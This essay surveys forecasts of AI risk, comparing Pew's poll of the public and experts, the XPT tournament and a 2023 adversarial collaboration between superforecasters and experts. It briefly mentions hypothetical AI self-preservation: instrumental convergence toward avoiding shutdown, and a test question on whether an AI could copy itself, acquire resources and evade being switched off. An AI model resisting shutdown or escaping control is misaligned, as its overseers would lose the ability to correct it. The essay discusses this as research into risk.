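The widest gaps appear in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the AI expert population.

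| Answer | AI experts | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
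| Very or extremely concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |

The results resemble those from the UK. Experts and the public were about equally concerned about inaccurate information and bias, but experts were over three times as likely to expect AI to be good for the country. Gender explains only a little of that gap. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect, and most of the experts surveyed were men. If half had been women, the experts' figure would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's.

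On some questions, the experts were no more optimistic than the public. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Majorities of both groups worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The question about major harm comes closest to extinction, and the public appeared more worried than the experts. Forty-six percent of experts called such harm unlikely, compared with 18 percent of the public. But Pew Research Center asked for a phrase instead of a percentage, and "major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to mass death. LEAP defined its harm event more precisely, and its experts gave a much higher probability than the public did. LEAP asked two years later and allowed six more years for the harm to happen, so the surveys aren't directly comparable. Still,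 LEAP's opposite pattern is a good reason not to treat Pew's result as evidence about extinction.

### Is the agreement on extinction unusual?

Researchers and the public gave similar probabilities for a speculative event, AI having subjective experience, when they answered the same question. The similar answers on extinction in the XPT are therefore not an isolated case. But the two groups don't always agree, since experts and the public gave very different probabilities for LEAP's smaller harm event.

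The groups may differ most on questions where knowledge of AI helps. Experts probably know more about how soon AI could drive a truck or how a software fault could damage a power grid. Knowing how to build AI is less useful for deciding whether a machine can feel pain or whether humanity will survive the century. In the study of subjective experience, the researchers were no more confident in their forecasts than the public was. But this doesn't explain why experts and the public gave almost identical answers about the future of cashiers and journalists, where technical knowledge should also help.

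If the explanation is right, agreement on extinction is weak evidence that either group's estimate is accurate, because both may be guessing. The two groups might also want different policies even if they gave the same probability. People who expect AI to cure diseases and make their own work easier have more reason to accept a 3 percent risk than people who expect to lose their jobs.

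## Why do superforecasters give lower numbers, and have they been more accurate?

In the XPT, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' on the same question. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people from both sides argued about AI risk for eight weeks.

### Eight weeks of argument

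*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute chose the 22 participants. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT and explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned group. Several of its members also had good forecasting records, so the two groups didn't differ simply in forecasting skill.

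The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Unlike in the XPT, a disaster with several hundred thousand survivors could therefore count, but only if humanity never recovered.

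The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Moderators ran about 35 video calls in which one person from each side had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Group | Median, start and end | Mean, start and end | Range at the end |
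| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25%, then 20% | 28.4%, then 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The debate itself persuaded hardly anyone. At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower number than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

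When the project ended, these sceptics could list most of the other side's main points, so it is harder to believe that they didn't know the arguments for AI risk, as some readers of the XPT results had suspected of the superforecasters. But the organisers had picked people for disagreeing, and the concerned group's starting median was 25 percent, compared with 3 percent for the XPT's AI experts. The study is therefore better evidence about why people disagree than about how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

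### Why the two sides disagreed

The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong before 2100 for humanity to die out. They argued that killing everyone would be hard, even for an AI that killed a great many people. They saw little evidence that AI systems would aim to harm people on that scale, and they expected developers to make progress on controlling them.

The concerned participants thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive. They pointed to fast AI progress, the lack of any known method for making very capable AI do what people want, and competition that rewards careless companies. Many also believed in instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

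A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on which list of steps a person starts from. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 25 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1 percent.

If survival requires five things to go right, and each has a 95 percent chance, the risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent.

These figures are close to the two groups' starting medians, though neither calculation assumes an extreme view about any single step. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* said that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. If so, the sceptics had missed the direct reply to their own main argument.

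The groups also started from different comparisons, the sceptics from how slowly the world usually changes and the concerned participants from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, and there are no data on advanced AI to show which fits better.

The groups also disagreed on what counts as evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, but said they would react to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, also finds different standards of evidence behind the dispute. It records one view that a probability estimate is valid only if similar events have happened before and the mechanism is known. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out both the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent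 and the other side's estimate of 20 percent.

In the online discussion, one commenter suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because, unlike people who expect the future to resemble the past, it had to explain in detail how the future would differ. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group chosen for good predictions is a bad sign. The reply is a fair reason to distrust a figure like 20 percent. It gives much less support to a figure as low as 0.12 percent, because weaknesses in the argument for danger don't show that the risk is that small.

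### How much is about timing?

Superforecasters might give low numbers simply because they expect powerful AI to arrive late. In a survey after the XPT, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 13 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The superforecasters who answered that survey had a median of 0.225 percent for AI extinction by 2100. If all of that risk came from worlds where such AI arrives by 2070, the risk in those worlds would be

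0.225 / 13 = 1.7 percent.

The AI experts in the same survey gave a median extinction probability of 2 percent, without assuming that such AI arrives. Late arrival could therefore explain most of the XPT gap, but only if we make the generous assumption that the superforecasters saw no danger in any other scenario.

The 2023 study makes this less likely. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics evidently expected a long period in which AI was very capable and people were still in charge. Some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities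 to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

The difficulty of killing everyone explains only some of the gap. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent, a 32-fold difference, compared with almost 170-fold for existential catastrophe at the end of the project.

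The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 percent, partly because that question covered a broad list of harms. The list included a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10, so a sceptic could reach 30 percent while expecting few deaths. The sceptics also spread the danger more evenly over the millennium. But a constant yearly risk that adds up to 30 percent in a thousand years gives about 2.7 percent by 2100, more than 20 times their figure for existential catastrophe. Either they expected most of the danger after 2100, or they were mostly thinking of harms that humanity would survive.

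Many sceptics were not relaxed about their own estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Could events before 2030 settle the argument?

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, tested 33 as quick forecasting questions and studied four in more depth. For each, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen by 2030 and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did.

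Rosenberg and colleagues use an example of a person who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some encouraging event. The person would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because their weighted average equals the current estimate:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25 percent.

By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent or higher. With any greater chance, the average of their possible later estimates would be above 0.1 percent.

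One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and the concerned group would be reassured if there were none. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. The actual result could move them further, because the average includes the less surprising outcome.

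No question did much better, partly because the two groups would respond to different evidence. The concerned participants wanted to know whether research on controlling AI would succeed. The sceptics would react more to new lethal technologies or to an AI harmfully seeking power. AI's near-term effect on the economy mattered little to either group. The organisers tested the questions one at a time, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show how people would react to several developments at once.

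For both groups, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among their own peers. The institute thinks people would mainly take such a change as a sign that important new information had come out, though some may just follow their colleagues. If they do, even good evidence could take a long time to bring the groups closer to agreement.

### Who predicted the short-run questions better?

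By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. These questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, scored everyone's forecasts on them.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with the experts judged on questions in their own fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate tournament groups, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The gap wasn't statistically significant. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

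Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so forecasts of little change were usually accurate. This mix of questions may also have lowered the public's accuracy, because members of the public often seem to write a few percent for events that are much less likely.

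AI was the great exception. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
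| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Their median year for AI winning an Olympiad gold was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

The experts gave each of the four results a probability about 2 to 4 times as high as the superforecasters did, and that ratio measures how strongly the result favours the experts. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who failed to foresee it would miss all of them. The combined evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is therefore probably closer in strength to that of a single result. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence, but multiplying them is only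 valid if the results are independent.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helped them with AI but misled them about climate technology.

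Other contests also suggest caution about the experts' lead on AI. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 57.1 percent on MMLU, and the best model reached 67.5. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters again expected too little progress in a follow-up contest for 2023, but experts expected even less.

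By 2026, superforecasters in LEAP no longer expected slower AI progress than experts either. They expected AI to master day-long software tasks two years earlier than the experts did. If low expectations of AI progress were part of the reason for superforecasters' 0.38 percent extinction estimate in 2022, that reason may no longer apply. Nobody seems to have published a newer extinction estimate from them that could show whether it does.

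### Did the most accurate people see less risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and found that the more accurate forecasters did not consistently give lower estimates of existential risk. Such a pattern would have been a good reason to prefer low numbers, but the correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero.

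This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Thirty-eight questions, many about related trends, can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well, and the tournament's participants had similar scores, so a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

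The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who most accurately predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of extinction and catastrophe from every source. This may mean only that low estimates were common. People often assume that others think as they do, so a person with a typical view could predict others' views well even if that view was wrong.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general tendency to expect disaster, or to give larger numbers, rather than from beliefs about AI.

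### Which group deserves more weight?

The argument for trusting superforecasters is based on their record of scored forecasts, which neither AI researchers nor the public can match. But in one major comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions were open for an average of only 214 days, and the XPT's question about 2100 covers a period more than 130 times as long.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. On some questions, the specialists' forecasts still beat a simple projection of past rates after 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. The researchers chose events that change slowly and have known causes, to give the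 forecasters a fair chance. Extinction through AI has neither feature, and the people who did well were specialists, not superforecasters.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes scoring people's forecasts of AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. That would at least test forecasters on the right subject. The review calls it an open problem whether such track records can be extended to long-term questions.

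Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show whose extinction forecasts were more accurate. If humanity survives AI until then, both groups will have given the correct outcome a high probability, 99.6 percent for the superforecasters and 97 percent for the experts. Telling a risk of 0.38 percent from one of 3 percent would take something like a hundred independent planets in the same position. The chance that all hundred survived would be about 5 percent if each faced a 3 percent risk, and about 68 percent if each faced a 0.38 percent risk.

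AI experts' technical knowledge seems to have helped them somewhat on the XPT's AI questions. It should help them judge how soon dangerous systems could arrive and whether developers can control them. It helps less with judging how hard it would be to kill everyone or how governments would respond, which the 2023 participants also disagreed about. A specialist in epidemics or an experienced political forecaster may know more about those questions than someone who designs neural networks.

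Superforecasters are also more independent of the field, which removes some sources of error but doesn't give them any information about AI. As the commenter who distrusted long arguments pointed out, people working on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. But many AI researchers' careers would suffer if the public thought AI was deadly, which could bias them the other way. And superforecasters built their reputations mostly on questions where little changed, so they have their own reason to expect too little change.

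The public is independent of both groups but had by far the worst record on the short-run questions, so its estimates should carry little weight as forecasts. They do show how much danger people think they are being asked to accept, which matters to a government whatever the true risk is.

A reader who can't choose between the experts and the superforecasters might combine their forecasts. The XPT provides some support for this, since the median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the result depends on the method. The two XPT medians, 3 and 0.38 percent, have an ordinary average of 1.7 percent and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 1.1 percent. For the final medians of the 2023 study, 20 and 0.12 percent, the two methods give 10 and 1.5 percent.

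The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one group is right but has no idea which, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are wrong by a similar amount in opposite directions. The short-run scores can't show which description is better.
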